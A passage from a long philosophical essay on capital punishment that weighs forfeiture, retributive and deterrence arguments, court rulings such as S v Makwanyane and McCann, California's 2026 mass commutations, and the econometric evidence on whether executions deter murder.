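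The comparison would also justify killing an innocent person with a deadly infection. Aquinas avoided this result by claiming that a man who sins falls away from human dignity, so that killing him can be good, as killing a beast can be. This claim is hard to reconcile with punishing a murderer, because if he had really become like a beast, he could no more deserve punishment than a beast could.

In *By Man Shall His Blood Be Shed* (2017), a Catholic defence of the death penalty, the American philosopher Edward Feser and the political scientist Joseph Bessette argue that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their crimes, and that some crimes are so grave that only death is proportionate. They conclude that the state may execute people who commit such crimes, since it may in principle give wrongdoers what they deserve. It need not always do so, because there can be good reasons for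 leniency.

The doubtful step is the claim that nothing less than death is proportionate. Proportion requires worse punishments for worse crimes, but it doesn't settle how severe the worst punishment should be. A state whose heaviest sentence is life without parole can still punish murder more severely than robbery. A defender of executions can reply that such a state has no harsher punishment for a man who tortures and kills ten children than for someone who commits a single murder. But a state that executes people for a single murder has no harsher punishment for him either.

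### A dignity that crime cannot remove

The Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its teaching, permitted executions if there was no other way to protect people, until Pope Francis revised it in 2018. According to National Catholic Reporter's *A lenten plea to Newsom*, the new text calls the death penalty inadmissible because it is "an attack on the inviolability and dignity of the person". The revision also mentions that modern prisons can protect the public, so a reader could still think that executions were acceptable when prisons were worse.

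*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, says that the death penalty violates every person's dignity "regardless of the circumstances". It distinguishes the dignity people have simply because they are human from the moral dignity they can lose by behaving badly. On this account, Aquinas was right that murderers lose a kind of dignity, but wrong that losing it makes killing them permissible. In *California bishop*, an opinion piece in The Sacramento Bee, a bishop writes that human dignity "is never lost", even after serious crimes. There are also secular versions of the position, such as Amnesty International USA's *Campaign Update* (2026), which opposes every execution, whether or not the prisoner is guilty.

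Kant would have agreed that a murderer keeps his dignity, but he still wanted murderers executed. The Church therefore has to explain why an execution violates that dignity when a life sentence doesn't. It answers partly that an execution takes away the prisoner's chance of redemption. Aquinas had already considered this objection, and thought that wrongdoers could repent when they faced death and that those who didn't probably never would have. But some murderers change only after decades in prison, and a state can't know in advance which ones will.

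### What a murderer forfeits

Those who think the ban protects only the innocent have to explain why guilt removes that protection. The usual explanation is forfeiture, the loss of a right through one's own wrongdoing. Ross held that someone who violates another person's right to life loses his own. In his view, the state then has no duty to spare the offender and may kill him, punish him less severely or let him go, depending on what would do the most good.

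If Ross is right, it is consistent to execute a murderer to prevent eighteen murders but refuse to execute an innocent man for the same purpose. The innocent man has a right that saving eighteen lives may not be enough to override. The murderer has lost that right, so preventing a single murder could be reason enough to execute him.

But it is unclear against whom the murderer loses his right to life. The English philosopher John Locke thought that where there was no government, anyone could kill a murderer, as they might kill a lion or a tiger. If a murderer has lost his right against everyone, a cellmate who kills him for his radio does him no wrong. In 1994 a fellow prisoner in Wisconsin beat the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer to death, and a court gave the attacker another life sentence. Someone who believes in complete forfeiture can say the court was keeping order in prisons or defending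 the state's sole right to punish. Most people would say the attacker also wronged Dahmer.

Perhaps a murderer loses his right to life only against the state. People sometimes lose a right against one party and keep it against everyone else. If a woman stops making her car payments, the bank may take the car, but her neighbour may not. Even so, the state can't do whatever it likes with a condemned man. Many supporters of the death penalty would be appalled if a state hospital killed him for his organs to save five patients, even though an execution would also kill him and would not save them.

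So the lost right must be narrower still, perhaps the right not to be killed by the state as punishment for murder after a fair trial. That gives sensible answers in the cellmate and hospital cases, but it comes very close to repeating that the state may execute murderers, which is what forfeiture was supposed to explain.

It is also unclear how long a murderer's loss of the right to life lasts. An attacker can regain his protection by dropping his weapon, because he is no longer a threat. A murderer who has spent thirty years in a cell may not be a threat either, so if he still lacks the right, it must be because of what he did. A defender of executions then has to argue from what the murderer deserves rather than from his rights.

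### Whether desert permits or demands an execution

Retributivists justify punishment by what the offender deserves. Some think desert only permits the state to punish, while others, including Kant, think it requires the state to punish. Kant held that a sovereign may not pardon one subject for a crime against another, because leaving the crime unpunished is the greatest wrong he can do to his subjects.

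Few legal systems work like that. In 2003 prosecutors in Washington State agreed not to seek the death penalty against Gary Ridgway, known as the Green River Killer, if he pleaded guilty and helped them find his victims' remains. He admitted 48 murders and went to prison for life. Kant would presumably have called this trading justice for information. Anyone who thinks this bargain was reasonable must accept that giving a murderer what he deserves has only finite weight, since the families' need to know what happened outweighed it.

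In *Justice, Civilization, and the Death Penalty* (1985), the American philosopher Jeffrey Reiman defended the weaker view. He accepted that murderers deserve to die, but argued that a state does no injustice by giving them less than they deserve, as long as the punishment is severe enough not to make light of the crime. He compared execution with torture. A torturer may deserve to suffer as his victims did, but a civilised state refuses to torture him, and nobody thinks it betrays his victims by sending him to prison instead.

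### Why not torture

Reiman's comparison between execution and torture is awkward for defenders of the death penalty, because nearly all of them reject torture. If a man tortures someone for three days and then kills her, a quick execution does much less to him than he did to her. He also seems to have forfeited his right not to be tortured, just as he forfeited his right not to be killed.

Kant required that an execution be free of any mistreatment that would degrade the humanity in the condemned man, and he condemned punishments such as quartering people or having dogs tear them apart. Defenders of this distinction between execution and torture can point out that a torturer uses a man's own pain to break his will. The victim may beg, betray his friends or lose control of his body, whereas a man facing execution can still pray, say goodbye and choose his last words.

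An abolitionist will answer that this understates how bad executions are. In *Reflections on the Guillotine* (1957), the French writer Albert Camus argued that hardly any murder is equivalent to an execution. For a murder to be equivalent, he thought, the killer would have to tell his victim the date of his death and then keep him locked up for months waiting for it. Killing a man also permanently ends the capacity to think and choose that torture attacks.

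Neither side's argument is decisive, but anyone who rejects torture as a punishment accepts that the state may not do certain things to a person even if he deserves them. Showing that a murderer deserves to die is therefore not enough to justify executing him. A defender of execution must also show that killing is not one of those things.

### Undeserving murderers and unequal courts

In *The Death Penalty and Deontology*, Steiker raises two objections to Kant, about blame and unequal sentencing, that apply even if some murderers deserve to die. A man whose parents beat him throughout his childhood, or who has a serious brain injury, may have had far less control over what he did.

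The best reply is that courts can take this into account. American juries in capital cases hear evidence about the defendant's background, and the US Supreme Court has banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities and people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. A state could go further and execute only murderers who planned their crimes and had nothing to excuse them. That would greatly reduce the number of executions without ending them. Steiker's objection still has force against any real system, because a jury has to choose between life and death even though it can't measure degrees of blame precisely.

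The other objection is that courts distribute death sentences unequally. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Entries tagged with “Gavin Newsom”* cites a 2024 *Los Angeles Times* editorial on California, where black defendants were 4.6 to 8.7 times more likely than others to be sentenced to death when the charges were similar. Ernest van den Haag, an American defender of the death penalty, replied to such objections that guilt is personal. In his view, a murderer does not deserve death any less because another escaped it, so the injustice lies in sparing the other one.

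Van den Haag's argument is a good answer to a prisoner who says he doesn't deserve to die, but not to one who says the court would have spared him if he had been white. If a school expelled only the black students who cheated, each of them might deserve expulsion, but the school should still stop expelling cheats until it could treat everyone alike. Van den Haag's supporters can object that prison sentences are unequal too, and few people want to close the prisons. But a state can't easily do without prisons, while many states do without executions.

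### The South African court

South Africa's Constitutional Court had to rule on these arguments in *S v Makwanyane* (1995). A lower court had sentenced two men to death for murders committed during a robbery. The country's interim constitution gave every person a right to life and to dignity and banned cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, but did not mention the death penalty. All eleven judges found the death penalty for murder unconstitutional.

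Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, wrote the main judgment. He called life and dignity the most important human rights, and held that the state must respect them in everything it does, including how it punishes criminals. He rejected the argument that murderers forfeit these rights, because the constitution gave them to "every person" and made no exception for people guilty of vile crimes. A philosopher could still argue that murderers lose a moral right that the law still protects. Chaskalson also rejected the argument that punishments should match crimes. He observed that the state doesn't blind a man who has blinded someone else, and that a long prison sentence can also express a society's outrage.

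Chaskalson took deterrence more seriously. The attorney general conceded there was no proof that executions deter murder better than long prison sentences, but argued that such proof was impossible because nobody can count the people who were deterred. Chaskalson answered that the state had to justify limiting a right. He thought the greatest deterrent was the likelihood of being caught, convicted and punished, which South Africa lacked at the time.

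The court did not treat the right to life as absolute. The constitution allowed limits on rights if they were reasonable, justifiable in a democratic society and, for punishments of this kind, necessary. Chaskalson therefore weighed deterrence, prevention and retribution against the destruction of life and dignity, the arbitrariness of death sentences and the risk of error. He also considered that the state could use life imprisonment instead. Under this approach, a future government with overwhelming evidence of deterrence could at least have argued for the death penalty.

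A separate clause barred any limit that negated the "essential content" of a right, which might have ruled out that argument. Chaskalson noted that an execution clearly does this from the prisoner's point of view, though perhaps not if the clause only requires society to go on protecting life in general. He did not need to choose between these readings, but under the first, no evidence of deterrence could have saved the death penalty. As it was, the court gave a murderer's life great but finite weight, and counted uncertainty about whether executions deter against the state.

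### California's 548 death sentences

Chaskalson was willing to assume that most South Africans supported the death penalty, but he did not think majority opinion could settle what the constitution required. California put the question to voters, who in 2016 rejected a measure to abolish the death penalty and approved one to speed up executions. But the state has not executed anyone since January 2006, and Governor Gavin Newsom suspended executions in 2019.

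On 5 November 2026, Newsom announced that he was commuting all 548 of California's death sentences to life without parole. *Newsom Seeks Commutations for 548 Californians Serving Death Sentences* (Castellano, 2026) reports that the prisoners are 529 men and 19 women, and that this would be the largest mass commutation of death sentences in American history if the state's Supreme Court approves it.

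Newsom gave his main reason in an open letter, quoted in *Gavin Newsom clears death row, commutes sentences for hundreds of prisoners* (Kuang and Duara, 2026). He wrote that "state-sanctioned killing is incompatible with California's values", undermines the legal system and "diminishes each of us". In 2019 he had put it more personally, saying that he couldn't be responsible for killing another person. That is an agent-relative reason, like Jim's reason not to shoot.

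He has also given more practical reasons. The Marshall Project (2026) lists racial disparities, the risk of executing innocent people and the high cost of trials and appeals. The state spends about $200 million a year on legal costs in capital cases. In 2019 Newsom also said that the death penalty had no value as a deterrent, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. If California had fair and accurate courts, cheaper appeals and good evidence of deterrence, these reasons would no longer apply, and only his objection to killing by the state would still protect a prisoner who was certainly guilty.

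As of early December 2026, the commutations are not all final. Under the state constitution, at least four of the Supreme Court's seven justices must recommend clemency for anyone "twice convicted of a felony" (At the Lectern, *Governor asks Supreme Court to OK clemency for six*, 2022). That applies to almost 400 of the prisoners, so Newsom can commute about 150 sentences without the court's approval. The court reviews such requests deferentially. By February 2022 it had approved all 42 of Newsom's requests that it had ruled on, though it had blocked ten from his predecessor, Jerry Brown. But those requests concerned individuals, and a retired state prosecutor, Ron Matthias, argued in a letter that the constitutional limit should prevent a governor from commuting sentences wholesale (reported in At the Lectern, *Clemency for death row felons...*, 2024).

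On 16 November the district attorneys of 30 counties asked the court to stop the commutations, arguing that Newsom had denied victims an "opportunity to be heard" (Lost Coast Outpost, *Prosecutors Ask California Supreme Court to Halt Newsom’s Death Penalty Commutations*, 2026). When a prisoner applies for clemency, the governor must notify the local district attorney and the victims or their families. Newsom answers that the rule doesn't apply because no prisoner applied and he acted on his own initiative. *California coalitions sue to block Gov. Newsom’s commutation* (Henderson, 2026) reports that some victims' families have joined the challenge. *California Supreme Court to Decide Whether Gavin Newsom Can Spare 548 Killers* (Charles, 2026) reported on 3 December that the court would rule before Newsom's term ends in January.

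The families object on moral as well as legal grounds. For *Victims’ families enraged at Newsom’s death row decision*, Sabalow (2026) spoke to Sandy Friend, whose eight-year-old son was raped, tortured and murdered in 1996. She objected that Newsom had wiped away every case at once "without looking at the details or looking into the eyes of the families". Many families had sat through decades of appeals because the state had promised them an execution.

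If the state may never execute anyone, no details of a case, however terrible, can justify an execution. Newsom could have read all 548 files and reached the same decision. But if some murderers deserve to die, commuting every sentence without asking which ones do ignores the most important question. Even an absolutist might think Newsom owed it to the families to meet them first, just as a doctor should explain a decision to a patient's family even when nothing they say could change it.

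It is harder to argue that the state owes victims' families the execution itself. Families disagree, and KTVU's *Some victim families support California's death row commutations* (2026) reports that one group has urged the court to approve Newsom's plan. If the state owed each execution to the victim's relatives, it could execute one murderer and spare another who was equally guilty, only because the first victim's mother wanted an execution and the second's did not. Kant would have rejected that, because he thought a murderer should die for what he did, whether or not anyone wanted it.

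The voters have a different grievance: they chose to keep the death penalty, and commuting every sentence looks much like repealing it. Newsom can reply that voters also left the governor and the court with the power to grant clemency. The death penalty also remains law, since only voters can abolish it, and prosecutors are still seeking new death sentences. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to keep the moratorium, but a later governor could lift it.

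## How executions differ from police shootings and other defensive killing

Most people who oppose executions would let a police officer shoot a man who is about to kill a hostage. Supporters of the death penalty often call this inconsistent. They argue that if the state may kill the hostage-taker to save one person, his life has only finite weight, and that nobody who accepts this can object on principle to killing a murderer to save others. In *S v Makwanyane*, South Africa's attorney general asked why a state that allows killing in self-defence should not execute a convicted murderer to deter others.

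This is a good objection to the view that all killing is wrong because every life has infinite weight, but not to a narrower constraint. An absolute rule against killing people who threaten nobody doesn't forbid killing hostage-takers, just as an absolute rule against opening other people's letters doesn't forbid people from opening their own.

Common judgements about self-defence also don't follow from adding up finite weights. If three men are trying to murder a woman, most people think she may kill all three to save herself. If each attacker's life counted for as much as hers, she would have to let them kill her, because three deaths are worse than one. The usual explanation is that attackers, however many there are, have no right to be spared during the attack.

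### A present threat and no other way to stop it

Defensive killing normally has to meet three conditions. The threat must be present or imminent. The killing must be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would stop the threat. It must also be proportionate, so nobody may shoot a man to stop him from stealing a bicycle. Shooting a man who is holding a gun to a hostage's head meets all three conditions. If an officer shoots him after he drops the gun and surrenders, the officer commits murder.

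A prisoner in a cell is in much the same position, and Chaskalson relied on this in answering the attorney general. People kill in self-defence during an emergency, he wrote, whereas a state executes someone long after the crime, when it has time to consider other punishments. He added that even in war an army may not kill captured soldiers once they are no longer a threat. openDemocracy's *It is 20 years since great anti-death penalty judgement* quotes another judge in the case, Ismail Mahomed, who called a planned execution "wholly and qualitatively different" from self-defence.

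Imminence seems to matter mainly as a sign that killing is necessary. If a kidnapper tells his victim that he will kill her in a week, and her only chance to stop him is to kill him tonight, most people would say she may. Likewise, a gang leader who orders murders from prison is still dangerous, and if the state could stop him only by killing him, the principle of defence would permit it. But a state that can execute a prisoner can nearly always take away his phone and his visitors first.

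Some police shootings don't fit the defensive model either. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein discusses officers who shoot fleeing suspects. She argues that killing someone whom the law presumes innocent is an excessive way to prevent his escape. Yet an officer may threaten to shoot to make him stop, and in at least some cases it seems acceptable to carry out the threat. The US Supreme Court allows police to shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he may harm others.

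If an officer shoots someone only to carry out a threat, the killing is more like an execution than an act of defence. Anyone who opposes executions because they aren't defensive should therefore oppose shooting a fleeing suspect unless he is dangerous. United Nations principles from 1990 similarly allow police to kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

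### Deterrence as self-defence

A defender of executions can accept that the prisoner is harmless but argue that his death would still protect people from other murderers. Several philosophers have tried to derive a right to punish from the right of self-defence in this way.

In *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, the American philosopher Daniel Farrell (1990) starts from the principle that if someone's deliberate wrongdoing forces another person either to harm him or to suffer harm herself, she may choose to harm him, within the limits of proportion. This explains why she may fight off an attacker. It may also explain why she can punish him afterwards. If other people see him get away with the attack, they may attack her too, and he is responsible for that extra danger. The principle gives her no reason to harm an innocent person, which helps to answer an objection discussed by Cogley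 (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, that self-defence theories would justify punishing the innocent.

Farrell points out that the principle allows only enough harm to make the victim as safe as she was before the attack, which seriously limits its use in justifying executions. Suppose leaving a murder unpunished would encourage one more murder, while an execution would prevent eighteen. The murderer is responsible for the danger of that one murder, but not for the other seventeen, which other people would have committed anyway. If a life sentence is enough to remove the encouragement, the principle doesn't justify executing him.

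An appeal to threats can justify more than this. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, derived the right to impose punishments such as confinement and loss of property from the right to make threats in self-protection. Farrell explains the idea with an imaginary machine that automatically retaliates against attackers and nobody can switch off. If everyone knows about the machine, it harms only people who choose to attack, and its owner seems entitled to install it. Quinn holds that making an ordinary threat and carrying it out is no different in principle from installing the machine.

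Farrell disagrees, because someone who makes a threat still has to decide whether to carry it out. He imagines two people on a desert island. One threatens to kill the other if attacked. The other attacks anyway but fails, then has a complete change of heart, and conclusive evidence shows that he will never hurt anyone again. A machine would kill him regardless, but Farrell thinks a person could then justify killing him only as retribution, since it would protect nobody.

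Farrell thinks a person may carry out a justified threat if not doing so would put her in more danger, because nobody would believe her next threat. The attacker might object that her credibility is at stake only because she chose to make the threat. Farrell replies that if decent people could never carry out their threats, they could not deter anyone for long. This argument could support executions if they deter murder, but the threat must also be proportionate. Farrell says Larry Alexander, the critic of thresholds, held the "very odd view" that people may programme machines to kill anyone who commits any act of aggression, as long as they give a warning.

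The legal philosopher Victor Tadros argues that offenders have a duty to let the state use them for deterrence. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives the example of Kim, who tries to kill a man by rolling a boulder down a hill at him. Because she put him in danger, she has a duty to stop the boulder, presumably even if doing so injures her. A review called *‘To Serve and Protect’* (2015) extends this reasoning to punishment, explaining that offenders can't undo their crimes, but by accepting a punishment that deters others, they can make their victims less likely to suffer similar wrongs again.

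Murder is a difficult crime for this theory, since the victim can't be murdered again. The murderer would have to owe protection to other people instead, and it is unclear how much he must sacrifice for them. According to a Rutgers review of his book *The Ends of Harm*, Tadros borrows the principle that if a wrongdoer has made it unavoidable that either he or someone else will be harmed, he should bear the harm himself, unless the other person's harm would be much smaller. Kim may have to let the boulder crush her if that is the only way to save Victor. It is harder to believe that she must die to make each of a million strangers very slightly safer, unless small risks to different people add up.

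### Using a prisoner's death

The usual reply to all these theories is that an execution protects people only by using the prisoner. An officer who shoots a hostage-taker would be just as satisfied if the man had fainted or never turned up. A state that executes to deter needs a prisoner to kill, and it needs other people to hear about it, since a secret execution would deter nobody. Faking the prisoner's death and hiding him abroad would deter people just as well, whereas faking the officer's shot would not help the hostage.

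In *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, Otsuka (1996) says Quinn thought that punishing someone solely to deter others would wrongly use that person as a means. Quinn therefore justified punishment by the right to threaten it. Otsuka disagrees, and thinks the right of self-protection can justify punishing an attacker to deter others.

Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, also doubts that the objection about using people is decisive. Locking up dangerous people sacrifices their interests for everyone else's safety, and most people accept that. She thinks necessity is a bigger problem for deterrent punishment. In her example, a woman works at the bottom of a well, and people keep falling in from a windy mountain path. Each time, she has to kill the falling person with a ray gun to avoid being crushed. She could put up a fence but never does. After dozens of deaths,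 it is hard for her to claim she had no choice.

Elzein thinks governments are in a similar position. They could reduce crime through preschool programmes, counselling for young offenders, better policing and lead removal, but often don't. She also cites evidence that the likelihood of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Sunstein and Vermeule's objection to waiting for better policies applies here too.

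Elzein accepts that neglect doesn't cancel the right of self-defence. If violent patients from a nearby laboratory keep walking in through a woman's open front door, she may still defend herself against the hundredth, though she was wrong not to close the door. But this doesn't support a state's case for executing a prisoner, because the prisoner isn't attacking anyone.

### The shootings in Gibraltar

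Judges also decide when a state may kill people for reasons other than punishment. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) by British soldiers in Gibraltar in 1988. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and that any of them could set it off by pressing a button. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers shot them. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, though police later found their explosives in Spain.

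The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to use lethal force in defence of others only if the force is "absolutely necessary". Tan (1995), in *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*, reports that the European Court of Human Rights found a violation by ten votes to nine after soldiers shot IRA suspects dead. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, and it did not hold that their actions in themselves violated the Convention. It blamed the people who planned the operation, because they could have arrested the suspects at the border, passed on guesses to the soldiers as certainties, and relied on men trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

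The judges accepted that a soldier may kill someone because of a reasonable mistake, so they did not give the suspects' lives infinite weight. But they also took into account the earlier chances to avoid the shooting, much as Elzein takes into account the woman's failure to build a fence.

### Passengers on a hijacked plane

In January 2003, an armed man in a stolen light aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed safely. Partly in response, Germany passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if that was the only way to stop someone from using it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down this power.

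The court held that the constitution allows limits on the right to life but never allows the state to violate human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked plane are helpless, and if the state shot the plane down, it would be treating them as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others". The judges rejected the argument that the passengers would die soon anyway, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long she has left to live. They called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to this. They accepted that the state must protect people on the ground, but said it must use constitutional means and protect the passengers too.

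Suppose a plane with 100 passengers is about to hit a stadium and kill 1,000 people there. If the air force shoots it down, 100 innocent people die, and if it doesn't, 1,100 do. Almost any finite weighting favours shooting it down, because the passengers lose only a few minutes of life. The court would not allow the government to make that calculation.

The court's explanation is open to doubt. It described the passengers' deaths as a means of saving others, but their deaths don't save anyone, since shooting down the plane would protect the people in the stadium just as well if it carried no passengers. Anscombe could have treated the deaths as a side effect, like those of civilians near a munitions factory, so the German rule protects innocent people more widely than hers did. The judges also worried about mistakes, since ministers would have to decide within minutes using unreliable information.

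The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. Doing so holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can prevent it at any moment by turning away. The court also found this proportionate. But it declared the whole provision void, even for such planes, because the federal government had no constitutional power to use military weapons in this way.

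The judges did not decide whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself. Their ruling concerned the use of the armed forces outside war, so it also left open what those forces may do in wartime.

### Targeted killings

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* on Israel's policy of killing suspected terrorists in the West Bank and Gaza. The petitioners said that by the end of 2005, Israeli forces had killed almost 300 members of armed groups in such attacks, along with about 150 nearby civilians. The court refused either to ban the policy or to approve all of it.

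The rule they applied protects civilians from attack except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Someone who took part once and then gave it up is protected again, and the army may not kill him for what he did. But a committed member of an armed group doesn't regain protection each time he rests between attacks.

The court set four conditions. The army must have reliable information about the target, and it must arrest him and put him on trial instead if it can do so without too much risk. There must be an independent investigation after each attack. The expected harm to innocent civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the court's example, soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his balcony even if they also hit an innocent neighbour, but they may not bomb the house from the air and hit dozens of residents and passers-by. The judges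 gave no numerical limit for cases in between.

This test requires soldiers to weigh innocent lives against the lives an attack would save, which the German court forbade. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Barak and colleagues were applying the law of war. But the neighbour beside the sniper is as innocent as a passenger on a plane and might have lived another fifty years. It is hard to explain why her death is easier to justify than the passenger's, except by saying that war has different rules.

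### From the battlefield to the prison

All three courts accepted that the state may sometimes kill an attacker, so none of them treated every life as having infinite weight. But none used a general exchange rate between lives. Their rulings depended on whether the person was a threat and whether the state could stop him in another way. A prisoner serving a life sentence is usually no longer a threat, and the state has already arrested and tried him. Someone can therefore agree with all three rulings and still oppose every execution.

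However, the rulings don't show that executions are wrong. When the court decided *McCann*, the article it was applying made an exception for death sentences, though separate protocols to the Convention abolish the death penalty for countries that accept them. A retributivist could also borrow the German court's reasoning about attackers, since Kant thought that executing a murderer held him responsible for his choices. But a murderer can no longer save himself by abandoning his crime, as the hijackers can by turning the plane around.

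An innocent prisoner is in an even worse position. The German judges were less worried about mistakes when only suspected attackers were on board, because people who meant no harm could show it by obeying orders to land. A man wrongly convicted of murder has no such way to prove his innocence. The state that executes him is also trying to kill him. This distinguishes his case from the Israeli court's acceptance of some innocent bystanders' deaths, which a defender of executions might cite, because soldiers who kill a sniper's neighbour are trying to stop the sniper.

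The comparison with the hostage-taker therefore doesn't settle whether deterrence could justify executions. People who object to using a prisoner's death to influence others can oppose executions however many murders they prevent. But those who object only that executions are unnecessary would have to reconsider if there were good evidence that each one prevented several murders that prisons and better policing could not.

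## What each weighting says about executions, with numbers

To judge the death penalty, anyone who gives a killing finite weight needs to know how many murders each execution prevents and how often the executed prisoner is innocent. Nobody knows either number precisely, but the evidence about innocence is much better than the evidence about deterrence.

### Where the eighteen came from

Sunstein and Vermeule used an estimate by the economists Dezhbakhsh, Rubin and Shepherd (2003) that each execution prevents eighteen murders, give or take ten. The estimate was based on data from 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996, according to *Statistical Evidence on Capital Punishment and the Deterrence of Homicide*, Rubin's 2006 testimony to a US Senate committee.

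Their model makes a county's murder rate depend on three probabilities: that the police arrest someone for a murder, that a court sentences an arrested person to death, and that the state carries out a death sentence. It also accounts for other influences, such as income, population density, age, race and the number of robberies. In their preferred version, if a state went from carrying out none of its death sentences to carrying out all of them, the murder rate would fall by 2.71 per 100,000 people.

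Suppose a state with seven million people passed ten death sentences six years ago, which is the delay used in the model. One more execution raises the share of those sentences carried out by ten percentage points. In the model, the murder rate then falls by 0.271 per 100,000, which means about 19 fewer murders. A similar calculation for the average death penalty state in 1996 gives about 18.

It is hard to show that the executions caused the fall. A rise in murders may lead voters to demand more executions, and a state that toughens its criminal justice policy may both execute more people and lengthen prison sentences. Dezhbakhsh and colleagues tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are factors that change how often a state executes people but don't affect murder in any other way. They chose police payrolls, spending on courts, prison admissions and the Republican share of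 the presidential vote. If a state votes more Republican, executes more people as a result, and then has fewer murders, they attribute the drop to the executions.

### Eighteen saved or eighteen killed

The economists shared their data and code with two critics, Donohue and Wolfers, whose paper *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate* (2006) reproduced the original results exactly and then made small changes. The published article described a single variable for the Republican vote, but the code had six, one for each presidential election from 1976 to 1996. Running the model as the article described it changed the estimate from eighteen murders prevented per execution to about eighteen caused.

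They didn't claim that the one-variable version was better, but the six-variable version has odd results too. Voting for Ronald Reagan in 1980 goes with fewer murders in that version, while voting for him in 1984 goes with more, and it is hard to think why.

Leaving out either Texas or California also reversed the result. In the preferred version of the model, each execution then led to a loss of about 42 lives without Texas, or about 29 without California.

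Donohue and Wolfers also applied the method to states in years when they had no death penalty. It should have found no effect, since those states weren't executing anyone. Yet five of the six versions of the model gave estimates of between 71 and 164 lives saved per execution. The instruments are probably connected with murder in ways unrelated to executions.

Another test, repeated 1,000 times, paired each county's murder rate with the execution figures and other data from a randomly chosen county. Any effect in such data must be due to chance, yet in 30% of the runs the model produced an estimate at least as large as the original eighteen.

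Executions are so rare that their effect on homicide is very hard to detect. In 2003 the United States had 16,503 homicides, 144 death sentences and 65 executions, and the homicide count changes a great deal from year to year for other reasons. Canada has executed nobody since 1962, but its murder rate moved almost in step with the American one for decades. Both rates rose in the 1970s, though many supporters of the death penalty blame the American rise on the Supreme Court's suspension of executions.

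An older estimate had a similar weakness. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich calculated that each execution prevented seven or eight murders. The US solicitor general cited his work to the Supreme Court in 1976, the year the Court allowed executions to resume. Peter Passell and John Taylor then showed that the result depended heavily on the years from 1963 to 1969, when executions were coming to a stop and murders were rising. When they used only the years before 1963, they found no deterrent effect.

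Rubin told the senators that all twelve refereed papers from the previous decade had found a deterrent effect, and that each execution deterred 3 to 18 murders. He objected that Donohue and Wolfers had published in a law review, and said its student editors weren't competent to check the statistics. Dezhbakhsh and Rubin (2011), in *From the 'econometrics of capital punishment' to the 'capital punishment' of econometrics*, argued that their own findings were robust and that the critics had examined too few studies to dismiss the whole literature.

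The point about the law review is weak, because the editors' lack of training doesn't explain why the answer changed from plus eighteen to minus eighteen. The twelve papers are also weaker evidence than twelve independent studies would be, because several of them analyse the same states over almost the same twenty years. The two sides disagree about what the papers found. Rubin counts a paper by Lawrence Katz, Steven Levitt and Ellen Shustorovich among the twelve, but Donohue and Wolfers describe it as finding no robust evidence of deterrence.

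### Why the studies can't settle it

In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed more than three decades of this research. Its report, *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, concludes that the studies can't show whether executions raise the murder rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, and advises policymakers not to use them.

One reason is that no study took account of how states punish the murderers they don't execute. The question is how much more an execution deters than a long prison sentence does. If states that execute more people also keep other murderers in prison for longer, the longer sentences, rather than the executions, may be deterring murder.

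The committee also thought researchers knew too little about how potential murderers see the risk of execution. States had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976. Researchers can calculate the risk in several ways, the results depend heavily on which they choose, and nothing shows that one is better than another. The committee doubted that a person considering murder could work out the risk at all.

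This criticism applies equally to studies that find no deterrence. The National Research Council says that a lack of evidence favours neither side. Opponents of executions can therefore fairly say, as the Death Penalty Information Center did in March 2026, that decades of research have produced no credible evidence of an effect on homicide, but not that research has shown there is no effect.

*Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, a *Journal of Quantitative Criminology* article with the same title as the committee's report, shows how much the estimated effect of a death penalty law depends on researchers' assumptions. Under the weakest assumptions, the law might substantially raise or lower the number of homicides. Some stronger assumptions imply that it deters murder, and others imply that it causes more.

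### When states stop executing

More recent researchers have studied states that stopped executions or abolished the death penalty, often using a method called synthetic control. For each of these states, they combine data from several other states to create an artificial one whose murder rate followed the real state's before the change. They then check whether the two rates diverge afterwards.

Oliphant (2022), in *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, did this for Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania, with data from 1979 to 2019. All four states had fewer homicides than the method predicted, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Heflin (2023), in *The Impact of Execution Moratoriums on Homicide Rates*, also studied moratoriums in four states and found no significant effect. Parker (2021), in *Death Penalty Statutes and Murder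 Rates*, compared seven states that had abolished the death penalty with 29 that had kept it, and found no evidence that having the law deters murder, even murder by strangers, which in theory should be easier to deter.

These results count against the idea that murders rise sharply when a state gives up the death penalty. But they are weak evidence about states that execute people often. New Jersey hadn't executed anyone since 1963, and Pennsylvania had executed only three people since the 1970s, so a potential murderer in either state had little reason to notice the change. Oliphant warns against assuming that other states would see the same results.

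Texas provides better evidence. It scheduled no executions from April 1996 to April 1997 while a court considered a new law on appeals, and Donohue and Wolfers found no unusual rise or fall in its homicides. A year is a short time, though, and murderers may have expected executions to resume.

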